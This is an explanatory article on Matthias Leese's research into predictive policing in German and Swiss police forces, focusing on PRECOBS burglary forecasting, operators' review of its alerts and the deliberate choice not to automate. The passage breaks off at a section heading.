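# Matthias Leese on predictive policing and the choice not to automate

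## Leese's claim, the fieldwork and the software

Predictive policing is the use of data analysis to estimate where and when crime is likely, or who is likely to commit it. The term dates from 2008 in the United States, and within ten years several police forces in Germany and Switzerland were trying out predictive policing software, mostly against burglary. Matthias Leese, who studies how security organisations use technology, argues that the police let such software do less than it technically can, often on purpose. The forces he studied could have let the software send out its forecasts unchecked, but they chose to have a person approve each one first.

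Non-automation means leaving a step to a human although the software could carry it out. Leese made the argument in "Security as Socio-Technical Practice", a 2021 article in the *Swiss Political Science Review* that is eight pages long, according to the University of Zurich's list of his publications. The evidence is in *Criminal Futures* (2021), a book he wrote with the sociologist Simon Egbert. This account follows the book and related papers.

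The first chapter describes a Monday morning in a Swiss police station in the summer of 2016. An officer loads the city's burglary data from the weekend into a notebook computer and runs a program called PRECOBS. The program produces a set of alerts, each marking an area where it estimates a raised risk of further burglaries within 72 hours. The officer checks the data behind each alert. He dismisses one because the burglary behind it looks to him like the result of trouble in a relationship, and so probably a one-off. He confirms the rest, writes a short memo on each and sends the memos to the department that plans patrols.

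Egbert and Leese compare this with a 2012 IBM commercial in which the equipment in a patrol car directs an officer to a shop before the robber arrives. That officer only has to read a screen and drive, whereas the one in the Swiss back office does a fair amount of work, including disagreeing with some of the software's output.

Leese was a senior researcher at ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies when the book came out. He now directs Digital Public Governance, a research area in the University of Zurich's political science department. According to the university's *Research Focus* page, he studies how digital transformation affects governance, especially how digital infrastructure and algorithms change the work of security organisations.

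### The fieldwork

Egbert and Leese thought that much of the earlier research examined algorithms and left out the police organisation around them. They treat predictive policing as a sociotechnical system, which means studying software, people, rules and routines together. The approach comes from science and technology studies, a field whose scholars reject both the view that technology is a tool people fully control and the view that it is an outside force that reshapes society by itself. In *The politics of security and technology in Switzerland*, the introduction to a journal debate that covers predictive policing, Dunn Cavelty and Hagmann (2021) likewise warn against assuming that a technology has effects of its own on politics.

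Departments set up the same product differently, so nobody can tell from the product alone how a department works with it. PRECOBS can colour the squares of a map from green to red according to the number of past burglaries in each. Some departments in the book kept the colours because they made the map easy to read. Others objected that patrol officers went almost exclusively to the red squares and neglected the yellow and green ones.

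The approach also explains why the researchers followed each forecast through the organisation. They describe predictive policing as a chain in which officers record crimes as data, software analyses the data, somebody turns the result into maps and messages, and patrols act on them. The patrols may change where crime happens, and the new crimes become new data. At every handover one group has to persuade another, and a forecast can stop there if, for example, planners have no spare patrol car or an officer overlooks the email.

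Between 2016 and 2019 the two worked with 11 police departments, four in Switzerland and seven in Germany. They held 62 interviews, most of them with police officers, from crime analysts to patrol officers and senior managers, and some with the people who designed and programmed the software. They also sat beside analysts at work. In 2018 they attended a meeting where police from Germany, Switzerland and Austria gave feedback to the manufacturer of PRECOBS, and they ran a workshop for Swiss forces. They wrote 40 field protocols from their observations and collected 378 documents, including manuals, evaluations and parliamentary debates. Some of the documents were internal, and the police did not allow the researchers to cite them.

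The project continued after the book, and Leese later reported totals for 2016 to 2022 of 12 departments, 69 interviews and 375 documents (slightly fewer documents than the book reports). Six of the 12 departments had started with commercial software, and four of them stopped using it during or after the research, so the book describes routines as they were during the fieldwork.

Egbert and Leese admit that their findings may not generalise easily, because each German state and Swiss canton organises its own police, and even neighbouring forces differ in budget, strategy and political direction. They therefore present the work as a view of several sites rather than a formal comparison, though they add that their results agree closely with other research on digitisation and security.

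Every department in the book was using prediction software, testing it or building its own, so the sample leaves out forces that considered it and declined. The canton of Solothurn, for example, decided against PRECOBS, according to *Precobs* (2023) by AlgorithmWatch, a group that tracks automated systems in public use. The word "deliberately" also calls for caution, because the evidence that police meant to hold the software back is largely testimony from officers explaining to visiting researchers how and why they had set up the work this way. Watching an analyst work can confirm that a person makes the decision, but it is much weaker evidence of what the department intended.

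### How PRECOBS produces an alert

PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System) comes from the German company IfmPt and was the only commercial German-language program for crime prediction at the time of the fieldwork. Six of the 11 departments used it at some point. Swiss police have used it since 2013, in the cantons of Zurich, Aargau and Basel-Land, though AlgorithmWatch records that Basel-Land stopped in 2020 because the program no longer met the canton's requirements for crime analysis.

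PRECOBS flags areas where further burglaries are likely but does not identify who might commit them. Some American systems make forecasts about individuals. From 2013, for example, the Chicago police kept a "heat list" of people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot.

The software is based on a finding from criminology about near repeats, which are further burglaries close in place and time to an earlier one. Researchers have tested the pattern most extensively for burglaries of homes. The usual explanation is that the burglar is a rational professional. He has scouted a neighbourhood, learned which houses are worth the trouble and got away with it once, so a second burglary nearby takes less effort and carries less risk than starting elsewhere. He strikes several times in quick succession and moves on before the police can react. If that is right, the police know roughly where to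 be for a short period after the first burglary.

A department that adopts PRECOBS starts with a simulation. The software works through past burglary records as though the later crimes had not yet happened, and the exercise shows which areas have been prone to near repeats. These areas become the baseline, with separate versions for different seasons, since burglars like the hours between dusk and the residents' return from work. After that the routine usually runs once a day:

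1. Burglary reports go in. The software needs only a few facts about each case: the time, the method, what the burglar took, the type of housing and the location.
2. The software checks for triggers and anti-triggers, features of a burglary that count for or against expecting a near repeat. A window drilled open without noise and a theft of jewellery suggest a professional. A smashed window and a missing television suggest an amateur, because breaking glass is loud and a television is awkward to carry off.
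3. If a burglary with the right triggers falls inside one of the areas prone to near repeats, the software issues an alert. By default it draws a circle of 400 metres around the burglary. The alert normally stays active for five to seven days, longer than the 72 hours in the scene at the Swiss police station.
4. An operator, the police analyst who runs the software, reviews the alert and accepts or rejects it. The screen helps by marking missing data in yellow, triggers in blue and anti-triggers in magenta.
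5. For an accepted alert the operator produces a memo, usually one page, with a map, the dates and the details of the original burglary. Some departments add advice, such as uniformed patrols at certain hours. The memo goes by email to central planning, then to local stations, where supervisors brief the patrol officers before a shift. By then most departments have cut it down to little more than the map.

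Egbert and Leese call the PRECOBS algorithm "not self-learning but deterministic", meaning that the same burglaries under the same settings give the same alerts. People can change the settings, and the baseline areas are updated regularly, but the program does not rewrite its own rules. HunchLab, an American product built on machine learning, continuously adapts to the data it processes. Kaufmann, Egbert and Leese (2018), in *Predictive Policing and the Politics of Patterns*, distinguish four styles of finding patterns in crime data and argue that a finished pattern tends to hide the reasoning about crime that went into it. The reasoning behind PRECOBS is at least easy to state, since it assumes that professional burglars come back to the same area.

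The program predicts only the repetition of a crime already on record. It cannot warn of the first burglary in a series, and it is designed to ignore amateurs. One developer told the researchers that any capable police officer could do the same analysis, and that the machine's advantage was that it does not get tired. Egbert and Leese more or less agree. They consider the model not very complex and think its main contribution is speed, since forecasts made by hand tended to arrive after the burglars had left.

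It is unclear whether the speed prevents burglaries. The authors think it almost impossible to credit the software with preventing a crime, because so many other things affect the number of burglaries. AlgorithmWatch reports no correlation between the use of PRECOBS in the three Swiss cantons and falling burglary figures. Leese's argument about non-automation does not depend on whether the software prevents burglaries. The program's simplicity strengthens his argument somewhat, because the police insisted on a human decision even where an experienced analyst could have reproduced the program's work.

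### Levels of automation and the loop

Egbert and Leese start from a scale of ten levels of automation that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank set out in 1978. It runs from a system that offers no assistance to one that carries out every task by itself, without regard to the human operator. Designers use the scale to decide how much work to hand over, how much control the operator should keep and what the screen has to show.

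For a long time, researchers on human-computer interaction aimed for the highest level of automation because it would free people for more useful work. They became more cautious when their own experiments showed that operators of highly automated systems lose track of what is going on and become less skilled. This is a serious problem when the system fails and the operator has to take over. Some of these researchers now recommend the middle levels, at least where mistakes can do a lot of harm.

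The scale applies to individual tasks, so a single system can sit high on it for one task and low for another. For example, PRECOBS as the police ran it searched for triggers and calculated risk without human help, but the police kept a human involved in deciding whether to pass on an alert. One interviewee told Egbert and Leese, "You could have it fully automated, but we chose not to", and added that the technology was ready and could have handled personal data as well.

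Military writing on decision-making has two phrases for the person's role in such an arrangement. A human *in* the loop must approve the next step before the process can continue. A human *on* the loop supervises a process that continues unless they intervene. The two can look alike on an ordinary day, but they differ in what happens when the officer does nothing. If the Swiss officer had been ill that Monday with no colleague to replace him, a department with a human in the loop would have sent out no alerts, while one with a human on the loop would have sent out all of them, including the one about the couple.

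Every department in the book kept its operator in the loop, for reasons including the law and doubts about the crime data. This gives the operator a chance to reject an alert but doesn't ensure that they think about it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even against one's own judgment. People are prone to it because they assume the machine is accurate and impartial, and often because they have little time. An operator with a strong enough bias would confirm every alert, and the department would still formally have a human in the loop.

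## Why police departments kept a human decision

In the departments that used PRECOBS, the software did the calculation and people did most of the other work, including checking the burglary records before the run, approving the alerts and sending them out. One interviewee told Egbert and Leese that producing an alert was not complicated, and that the work was in deciding whether to distribute it.

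The police could have automated these other steps as well. A program that can draw an alert on a map can also email the map to a police station. One interviewee said that full automation was possible but that the department had declined it, and added that a fully automated system "makes no sense". PRECOBS would process burglary data as soon as they arrived, the interviewee explained, so the department needed an operator who could look more closely at the crime and judge it with some knowledge of criminology.

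IfmPt, the manufacturer, took a similar view. It warns that the software's assessment of a situation may differ from a person's, and it designed the coloured markings on the screen for an operator who reviews every alert. A department that bought PRECOBS may therefore have kept a human decision simply because the product was designed for one, which somewhat weakens the case that the choice was deliberate. But the departments that wrote their own software also kept an operator in the loop.

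### Doubts about the burglary data

One officer said bluntly that they would never trust a machine completely and would always check whether its conclusion matched their own. In the chapter *Data and the need for speed* and the one after it, Egbert and Leese trace much of officers' distrust to the data.

Police departments keep burglary records in two kinds of database. Investigators add verified information about the time, the place and the stolen goods to a case file database, which is fairly reliable but fills up slowly as the investigation goes on. A process management database mainly helps the department keep track of who is responsible for what. It usually opens a file automatically when somebody contacts the police, and patrol officers enter whatever they saw at the scene or heard from the victim.

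For forecasting, the departments chose the faster database. They had little choice, because the theory of near repeats assumes that the risk of another burglary nearby falls steeply after the first 72 hours. By the time investigators have verified a burglary, the series may be over. One interviewee said that crime analysts are already working with an entry half an hour after an officer makes it, although nobody has validated it. Officers choose the wrong category, or a general one where a specific one exists. A description may be wrong because of a misunderstanding at four in the morning.

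Such mistakes matter a good deal because the program relies on only a few facts about each case. If an officer records the wrong method of entry, the software may find a trigger where there was none. It can mark an empty field in yellow, but it cannot detect a false entry. Operators can look for more information and fill the gaps, and the departments expected them to do this for every alert.

Egbert and Leese call the problem "homemade" because the police produce the data themselves. They say officers doubt that the software can make sense of records that their colleagues may have got wrong. This doubt is narrower than a general suspicion of machines and may be less permanent. If a department could verify its burglary records within an hour, much of this argument for a human operator would disappear.

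### Missing circumstances and the need to justify patrols

Even accurate records leave out things that an experienced officer would want to know. One analyst said that "these list values never give you the entire story". Another described an alert for a flat that had stood empty for four weeks. The software had recorded the break-in but not the vacancy. Somebody may have broken in to find a place to sleep, in which case there was no reason to expect a professional burglar to return to the area.

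Adding a field for vacant homes would let the software get this case right, but somebody would have to keep the field up to date, and the next misleading burglary would probably be misleading for a different reason. The officers thought software was good at finding patterns across many cases but much worse at judging an unusual one. This is plausible, though their examples come from operators who were certain they had been right to reject an alert. A proper test would compare the rejected alerts with the burglaries that followed.

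The police also have to justify sending officers into a neighbourhood because of a crime that is forecast but has not happened yet. If the data are skewed, the residents may face more police attention than they should, while another neighbourhood gets too little. Egbert and Leese argue that departments therefore need to be able to retrace how they reached a decision. One senior officer in Leese's research said that when someone asks about a decision, the police cannot answer that the machine told them what to do.

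Better data would not remove this need, but meeting it may not require a person to approve every alert. PRECOBS follows fixed rules, so a department could explain an unchecked alert by pointing to the burglary and the triggers that set it off. However, it could not show that anyone had considered whether the rules made sense in that case. The operator's review makes this possible, provided the operator actually considers the question.

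Police departments also kept a human decision because patrols are scarce, and acting on a wrong alert sends them to the wrong place.

### Why speed adds little

Checking takes time, and the software's main advantage is speed. The departments could accept the delay because home burglars tend to strike at similar times of day. In autumn and winter, they prefer the three or four hours between nightfall and the residents' return, when dark windows show which homes are empty. The police then have about 20 hours before the burglar is likely to try again.

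In one department that Egbert and Leese studied, most burglary reports arrived between 16:00 and 02:00. Few officers were on duty then, and the supervisor responsible for checking the records was usually too busy to do it, so the day shift checked them instead. That shift began at 07:00 and held a meeting at 08:00, and the records were ready by 09:00 or 09:30.

Across the departments, operators usually started the analysis between 10:00 and 11:00 and had the reports ready to distribute 15 to 30 minutes later. This was early enough for the briefings before the next patrol shifts, and several hours before the burglar was expected to return at dusk.

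A fully automated system might have sent the alert on the evening of the burglary, but this would have helped patrols very little because nobody expected the burglar back until the following afternoon. Some departments even told patrols to ignore most of the period an alert covered. One department labelled burglaries *giorno*, *sera* or *notte* (day, twilight or night). An alert after a twilight burglary stayed active for seven days, but patrols covered the area only at twilight.

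Two departments tried running the software more often. One ran it twice a day so that early evening patrols would have fresh information. Another added an evening run but soon found it of little use, because it expected hardly any home burglaries at night and the morning run picked up any new data. An interviewee from a department with one daily run compared it to a weather forecast, which people check in the morning and do not want revised all day. Patrol officers have other work, and constant new alerts would overburden them.

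Egbert and Leese conclude that going faster would be technically possible but would add nothing to crime prevention. This holds for this kind of burglary because the police had almost a day, and the operator's review used up only a small part of it. We cannot tell from this case whether the same departments would insist on a human decision where a few minutes mattered. In other police work, Netzwoche's *KI im Kampf gegen Verbrechen* (2026) reports that police are adding AI to their systems in response to criminals who use it, and that they hope to become considerably faster.

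### What other Swiss officials said

Departments other than those Egbert and Leese visited also preferred to leave the decision to a person. Between April 2019 and February 2020, another group of researchers interviewed 32 people who worked for the police or the penal system in 14 Swiss cantons. In the three cantons using PRECOBS at the time, a person decided whether to send extra patrols, and users examined every result closely.

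The researchers judged that Swiss criminal justice had a low level of automation. Many of the tools were little more than digital versions of paper checklists. Every interviewee rejected fully automating decisions, and some argued that an algorithm lacks common sense and cannot take responsibility.

The nearest thing to an exception was in the penal system. Cantons used a program that sorted convicted offenders into groups A, B and C, using fixed thresholds and information from police files and criminal records. The groups indicated who needed a closer assessment. Experts made the later decisions, but the program strongly influenced which cases reached them.

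Almost all the interviewees said they would follow their gut feeling if a tool contradicted it, which is the opposite of automation bias. When a tool agreed with them, they valued the result as support for a decision they had to defend to others. The researchers wondered whether such tools had any real effect or merely provided "pseudo-legitimation". People do make the decision themselves, but the software may do little more than help them justify it.

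These answers call for some caution because the researchers found their interviewees through the departments, which may have put forward people who shared the official attitude. In *Predictive policing and negotiations of (in)formality*, Ajil and Staubli (2023) used documents and exploratory interviews with officers and developers, and also found that people remain central to how Swiss police use predictive tools. But they noticed a general lack of awareness of possible harm, and suggest that it may come from a specifically Swiss habit of playing down how much the tools affect decisions. If they are right, an officer who says the software only supports the decision may be sincere and still underestimate its influence.

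### Giving up commercial software

Many departments also wanted control over the software. Leese's longer study included the four departments that dropped their commercial product and six that had built their own tools from the start. Leese examined how the police argued for this control among themselves and found three main concerns.

One reason was control of the data. A manufacturer needs real crime records to work out which areas are prone to near repeats. A company representative told Leese that the company has to repeat this work regularly, because burglars change their behaviour once patrols start to target them. Some police did not want a company looking at their data, even under a confidentiality agreement, and doubted that citizens would like it. Departments with their own tools also valued knowing exactly which data went into them and why.

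Officers also complained about black boxes, systems whose workings the user cannot inspect. One department asked major vendors whether it could experiment with their products, and none agreed. An analyst remembered a company that refused to allow an independent evaluation of its code. Secrecy seems to have bothered officers more than complexity did, at least with PRECOBS, whose basic model is simple. Two of the three cantons using it in 2019 and 2020 said they clearly understood how it worked, while the third found the algorithm not fully transparent.

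The remaining concern was public accountability. Police wanted to be able to tell a prosecutor or judge which data they had processed and how they had concluded that the risk was raised.

These arguments are about who owns the calculation, which is separate from who approves the alerts. A department could write all its own software and still let it send out forecasts unchecked. Leese also warns that state-owned tools are not necessarily better than commercial ones, and that the police may make the right choice for the wrong reasons. He leaves open whether the departments he studied are typical.

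Some Swiss police lost interest for simpler reasons. In April 2020 the Aargau police complained that there were now too few burglaries for PRECOBS to use, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*. Most officials from cantons that had never bought such software cited the lack of evidence that it worked and doubted that it was worth the cost.

Solothurn decided against PRECOBS and uses PICAR instead, as AlgorithmWatch notes. PICAR, which the University of Lausanne developed, stores details of property crimes in a structured form. Solothurn's analysts find the connections between the crimes, a task that PRECOBS automates.

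### Which systems remain in use

PRECOBS is less widely used now than it was during the fieldwork. In *New technology, old injustice*, a June 2025 report that draws on research from 2023 and 2024, the civil liberties group Statewatch counts three German states that use software to forecast where crime will happen, down from six in 2018. Berlin uses KrimPro, Hesse uses KLB-operativ, and North Rhine-Westphalia uses SKALA, which its police developed themselves.

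Statewatch is inconsistent about whether German police still use PRECOBS. It leaves the program out of the systems it counts for the three states and writes that the Bavarian police "have used" it, but elsewhere describes it as in use in Germany. It also writes that police in some Swiss cantons "have been using" the program, without making clear whether they still do. The doubt concerns Zurich and Aargau, because AlgorithmWatch's June 2023 entry records only that Basel-Land stopped using it.

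Vieth-Ditlmann reports in *Automating Injustice*, an overview for AlgorithmWatch, that German police and criminal justice authorities use much more data analysis than they did a few years ago, including forecasts of places. This is compatible with the fall in the number of states using such forecasts if the remaining states use them more, or if most of the growth is in other kinds of analysis. Three German states, for example, license software from the American company Palantir, and police in Hesse use it to assemble profiles of individuals.

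Not all of the newer forecasting systems involve the same human decision as PRECOBS. Researchers spent about 75 hours observing police in one German state use a tool that the state's criminal police office had built. The tool analyzes police records and outside data, such as household incomes, with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the results of many decision trees. Every week it gives each residential quarter of about 400 households a burglary score between 1 and 100. The chance of a burglary in a quarter that scores 70 is much lower than 70%.

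The office passes on only the scores that the algorithm classes as reliable enough. Local analysts assess them and forward them to the patrol forces unless they have a reason not to, such as a surveillance operation in the same neighborhood or a large police operation that ties up the available officers.

A person still has to forward the forecast, but has less information to judge it by. A PRECOBS operator could look up the burglary behind an alert and ask whether a professional had committed it, but a score that combines many burglaries with household incomes has no single case to look up. The reasons the researchers give for holding a forecast back are also about police operations and have little to do with whether the forecast is right. Local forces then decide what to do with the forecasts they receive, and often they do nothing.

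## How analysts filter, adjust and override alerts

In the chapter that follows *Data and the need for speed*, Egbert and Leese describe how operators decide whether to pass on an alert. Operators formally have the final word, but many were unsure how far they could go against the software.

### The operator's job

Crime analysts used to search the records for patterns themselves and recommend how the police should respond. Egbert and Leese describe the analysts' new role with PRECOBS as a mixture of supervisor, researcher and quality control manager.

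Departments disagreed on who should do this job. Judging whether a burglary looks like the start of a series takes experience, but if the work consists only of pressing a button and checking the data, a layperson could do it, which would suit a shrinking budget. Most interviewees wanted someone with a background in crime analysis, good spreadsheet skills and positive staff evaluations. Departments that used PRECOBS usually chose operators from their own staff and sent them on a two-day course run by the manufacturer. Some also hired new analysts straight from university. Most kept a pool of three to six people who could run the software.

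The two-day course was short, but it mainly had to teach people who already knew about burglary how to use a fairly simple program. Gerstner (2017) evaluated a six-month trial of PRECOBS in the Stuttgart and Karlsruhe police areas for a Max Planck Institute, and interviewed all six operators, all of whom had worked on burglary before. Some would have liked more training, but the operators said they had learned the program quickly. Before loading the day's burglaries into the software, they could often tell whether it would issue an alert, which put them in a good position to notice when an alert made no sense.

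### Checking the burglary behind an alert

The operator starts with the coloured markings for triggers (blue), anti-triggers (magenta) and missing data (yellow). The yellow fields need the most work because the missing entry could be an anti-trigger. For example, a record may show a drilled window in blue but have a yellow field for the stolen goods. If the operator rings the officer who went to the scene and learns that the burglar took only a television, the alert looks much weaker.

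Operators can sometimes wait for more data before deciding on an alert. In the Stuttgart and Karlsruhe trial, the software took in new data three times a day. It issued an "early alert" when a burglary had some of the right triggers but the record contained too little information for a full alert. The operator could accept it, reject it or wait to see whether the next delivery of data filled the gaps. Operators told Gerstner that there were many yellow fields at first and fewer as the trial went on.

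The colours only cover what the record has a field for. The operator then looks for circumstances that would explain the burglary in some other way, such as the four weeks the flat in the earlier example had stood vacant. The same analyst described a burglary in which only a PlayStation was stolen. That probably meant a dispute between partners or something to do with drugs, and the analyst saw no risk of a near repeat. Another interviewee mentioned bicycles stolen from a basement. A basement technically counts as part of the flat, so the theft enters the data as a home burglary, but people who steal bicycles from basements are not the professionals the department wants to catch.

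Of these cases, only the vacant flat is clearly one that the software could not have handled without a human. Nothing in the burglary record showed that the flat was vacant, so somebody had to know it or find it out. The PlayStation was in the record, and a programmer could presumably add "games console and nothing else" to the list of anti-triggers. The basement is a classification problem that a better form might solve.

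Operators also disagree with each other. One said they would not pass on an alert if a witness had described the offender, because the burglar had probably noticed the witness and would stay away. Another knew this rule, which is also built into the software, but said their team still used such alerts if it knew of a burglary series in the area. Both positions are reasonable, but they mean that the same burglary could bring extra patrols to a street in one town and none in another.

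The review is better at removing bad alerts than at finding missing ones. In the Stuttgart and Karlsruhe trial, officers sometimes filed a home burglary under the wrong section of the criminal code, so the program never imported it. The operator could not correct the entry. Somebody had to ask the responsible colleague to correct it, which took time.

If a burglary happened outside the areas prone to near repeats but within 500 metres of one, operators could examine it and issue an alert by hand. Stuttgart's operators liked this function and created 74 of the 119 alerts there. Karlsruhe's operators created 19 of 87.

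### Sound alerts that patrols cannot cover

An operator may drop an alert because no patrol is free, even after finding nothing wrong with it. Alerts accumulate because each one stays active for several days while new ones arrive.

For example, a department that gets three new alerts a day, each lasting seven days, would have 21 active at any time after the first week if the operator accepted all of them. Accepting 50% would leave about 10 active at once, and accepting 80% would leave about 17.

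In *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*, Gerstner and Dohse (2023) evaluated a second trial, which ran in the same two police areas from August 2017 to June 2018. Police in Stuttgart spent an average of about 79 hours on each alert, and police in the Karlsruhe area about 31. At Stuttgart's rate, the 21 new alerts a week in the illustration would take about 1,660 hours of police time, or about 830 if analysts accepted half of them.

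The illustration is high for those two forces, which together accepted about one alert a day in the first trial. But one analyst described a similar situation to Egbert and Leese, with twenty active alerts, far more than the patrols could cover, and no criteria for choosing among them. The analyst picked some at random ("Maybe we go with number eight or number ten"), postponed the rest and sometimes realised afterwards that other alerts would have been a better choice.

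The same analyst said patrols could not keep up because, on a busy day between Thursday and Saturday, officers from stations near the city centre drove from a traffic accident to a burglary and then to a robbery, with no time to patrol a risk area. Most departments in the study had no separate units for patrolling risk areas. The analyst thought the forecasts would have no effect without extra staff.

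Egbert and Leese argue that predictive policing tends to increase the demands on police, because the software finds possible series that an analyst would have missed, and the police can hardly ignore a risk once they know about it. Its supporters often promise the opposite, that it will let the police do more with less. The police had meant the operator to judge whether an alert was plausible. Ranking twenty plausible alerts is a different task, and when the analyst chose at random, human involvement added little to the choice.

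Some departments took a more systematic approach and changed the criteria that the software used to calculate risk. One operator tightened the criteria when there were too many alerts, which produced fewer but better ones, and loosened them again when things were quiet. The operator added, "I have to know what I'm doing." Only experienced, senior analysts were confident enough to do this, because they would have to answer for it if burglars struck in an area that the new settings had excluded.

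Raising the alert threshold when patrols are short is probably better than dropping alerts at random, because it keeps the alerts with the strongest evidence, provided the criteria measure that. But operators can't review an alert the software never issues, so nobody checks the burglary behind it for details such as a vacant flat or a known series nearby. The map also becomes harder to read, because a neighbourhood without an alert may have a low risk or one just below the raised threshold.

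### What acceptance rates can show

Some departments told Egbert and Leese that they accepted about 50% of alerts, while others reported up to 80%. These rates do not show that the first group assessed alerts carefully while the second mostly accepted them without much thought.

An operator can reject an alert because the burglary looked like a one-off or because no patrol was available, and the rejection rate doesn't separate the two reasons. The rate also falls when an operator tightens the criteria, because this removes the weakest alerts before they appear, even if the operator judges the rest as critically as before.

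Alerts that operators create themselves distort the acceptance rate further. In the first Stuttgart and Karlsruhe trial, operators accepted 183 of 206 alerts, or 89%. But they had created 93 of the 206 by hand and accepted nearly all of those. Of the 113 alerts from the software, they accepted 94, or 83%. In the second trial, Gerstner and Dohse counted 272 accepted alerts out of 308. Operators rejected 25% of alerts in Karlsruhe and only 7% in Stuttgart, where they had again created most of the alerts themselves.

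An acceptance rate doesn't measure whether burglaries followed the alerts, but Gerstner also looked at this. Under a broad definition of a follow-up burglary, at least one followed 42% of accepted alerts and 30% of rejected ones, so the operators seem to have had some idea of which alerts to drop. The gap almost disappears if we count only burglaries within 600 metres and seven days, which followed 25% of accepted alerts and 22% of rejected ones.

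This does not show that the operators were guessing. Police patrolled the areas with accepted alerts and may have prevented some burglaries there, which would make those alerts look less accurate than they were. Near repeats also followed five of only 23 rejected alerts, so two more or fewer would change the rate substantially. Even a single rejection is hard to judge, because if no burglary follows, the operator may have been right, or the burglar may have planned to return and changed his mind.

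In an experiment during the second trial, a random draw decided whether an accepted alert went out to the patrols or stayed silent. Rejected alerts were not part of the draw, so the experiment does not show whether operators rejected the right ones. Among the silent alerts, another burglary followed nearby in about 33% of the automatic cases but only 16% of the operator-created ones. The numbers were small, and the operator-created alerts were by design outside the areas that the software had identified as most prone to near repeats. Still, the result does not support the idea that an experienced officer can extend the forecasts to new places without losing accuracy. Gerstner and Dohse are fairly confident that the automatic alerts were more useful.

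They also estimate that sending out an automatic alert prevented about half a burglary nearby on average, after allowing for factors such as the distance to the nearest main road. This gives a very rough idea of how many more burglaries happen when an operator mistakenly rejects an alert. It is probably an upper estimate, because it comes from alerts that operators had found convincing, and some of the burglars may have gone elsewhere.

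### Why rejecting an alert is harder than accepting it

Senior officers told operators that they could trust their own judgment and need not worry about the consequences of a wrong decision. Operators still worried and kept asking whether anyone could blame them for rejecting an alert that turned out to be accurate. Some hinted to Egbert and Leese that accepting a doubtful alert was safer than having to justify a wrong rejection later.

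Operators have more reason to fear blame for rejecting an alert than for accepting one. If they accept it and another burglary follows, the forecast was right, and PRECOBS records the burglary as a success. If none follows, patrols may have scared the burglar away. If they reject the alert and no burglary follows, hardly anyone will notice. But if one does, there is a record of the warning and of who dismissed it.

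Accepting an alert could also cause problems. Patrol officers in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe sometimes complained to the operators about an alert, though an explanation usually satisfied them. Officers also asked, three times during the experiment, why there had been no alert for a burglary when the random draw had suppressed it. One explanation was that patrol officers had themselves begun to think in terms of triggers.

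The official documentation made rejection harder still by telling operators to reject an alert only if they knew something that clearly contradicted the software's assessment. For example, the police might have arrested the burglar but not yet entered the arrest in the database. The stolen PlayStation is a borderline case by that standard, because it makes a private dispute likely but does not prove one. A shortage of patrols would not justify a rejection, because it does not affect whether the forecast is correct.

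Operators also had trouble explaining their doubts. Egbert and Leese expected them to cite formal criteria, such as an anti-trigger missing from the record, and were surprised by how often they mentioned a gut feeling instead. One said that an operator sometimes has to overrule the machine "even if it's just based on a gut feeling", and that the feeling was usually close. Another preferred to call it experience. If a wealthy neighbourhood of old houses had no burglaries all summer and then two or three in a row, this operator expected more within two to five days, whether or not the new burglaries formally counted as near repeats.

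The second operator's account is much easier to defend than the first, because it specifies the kind of neighbourhood, the sequence of events and the period of risk, which somebody could check against old records. Egbert and Leese accept that a gut feeling may be more accurate than the software, given how unreliable the data are, but they worry that it makes a poor argument. An operator who has to justify rejecting an alert may have nothing to show that is comparable to the triggers PRECOBS can display in blue.

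Operators who accept alerts for these reasons are not necessarily showing automation bias. Someone who forwards a doubtful alert to stay out of trouble may have no faith in the software. Teaching such a person about the software's weaknesses would change very little, because they already know about them. They need some protection if they act on what they know.

### A second reviewer, a team meeting and a checklist

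One department adopted a four-eyes rule, which required operators to discuss every alert with a colleague and explain why they wanted to accept or reject it before deciding. This made operators put their hunches into words and meant that two people shared the blame for a wrong decision. The rule also covered acceptances, which matters because requiring a second opinion only for rejections would have given operators one more reason to click "accept".

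The six operators in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe found a second opinion helpful mainly while they were still learning, and some worked through the alerts in pairs. A colleague can catch an analyst's oversight or personal quirk, such as a habit of dismissing every alert with a witness, but is less likely to catch a mistake that both would make. They look at the same incomplete record, and if both fear missing a burglary, they may agree to choose the cautious option.

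Another department discussed its alerts in a meeting every morning. A larger group is more likely to include someone who has heard about an arrest or remembers a similar burglary two streets away. It could also compare all the active alerts and decide which ones should get the available patrols. But the interviewee who described these meetings to Egbert and Leese also said that the team had no formal criteria for some of its decisions and went by gut feeling.

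The written checklist deals with this problem more directly. One department gave its operators a list of questions about each automatic alert, including these:

- Did the burglar enter the living area, or only a basement or garage?
- How recent was the burglary, and can the operator narrow down the time of day?
- Could it have been an inside job?
- Did anyone see or identify the offender?
- Are there signs that the police have already arrested the offender?

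An operator who suspects something is wrong can go through the list and may find a reason that a superior will accept. A new operator benefits from other people's experience, and two operators are more likely to treat the same burglary the same way.

But the checklist helps only with doubts that somebody anticipated. The operator would miss the vacant flat if none of the questions led them to ask who lived there. An operator in a hurry can also tick the boxes without finding anything out. The better a checklist works, the more it resembles the software's own list of triggers and anti-triggers. A programmer could fairly easily turn the question about basements into a rule, but a person still has to phone someone to find out about an arrest that is not yet in the database.

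All three measures help operators justify a decision when they make it. Operators do not learn from them whether the decision was right, so someone with poor instincts could go on trusting those instincts for years. A department could check its operators' decisions by reviewing rejected alerts every few months. Stuttgart and Karlsruhe already had the data for this, since the PRECOBS database recorded later burglaries for rejected alerts as well as accepted ones.

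## What human control does for accountability

Leese wants the police to keep a human decision, even though some operators picked alerts at random or accepted doubtful ones to stay out of trouble. Leese (2020), in *Predictive Policing*, a four-page policy paper from the Center for Security Studies, makes seven recommendations, which also close the book:

1. Police should treat data as a partial account that somebody made for a purpose, never as a true picture of the world.
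2. Analysis tools must always remain transparent and comprehensible, whether a department buys them or builds them.
3. Departments should in principle rule out full automation. Analysts must stay in the loop, and the software must not hide information from them or pass a critical point without their approval.
4. People must always make the decisions. Departments should encourage analysts to question the software's recommendations, and should write the right to override them into their own rules.
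5. Anyone who passes on a risk estimate should make clear that it is a possibility and not evidence.
6. Patrol officers should know that a risk estimate can change how they see and treat people.
7. Departments should assess what the software can and cannot do, and should not let it replace long-term work on the causes of crime.

Leese argues that full automation leaves people little or no chance to intervene when they doubt the data or the recommendation. The right to override is meant to counter automation bias. PRECOBS operators had a weaker version of this right, because their instructions let them reject a recommendation only on clear evidence.

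The departments did not literally follow the rule that people always decide. PRECOBS issues no alert for a burglary that lacks the right triggers, so the software alone usually determines that a street gets no extra patrols.

### Explaining a decision

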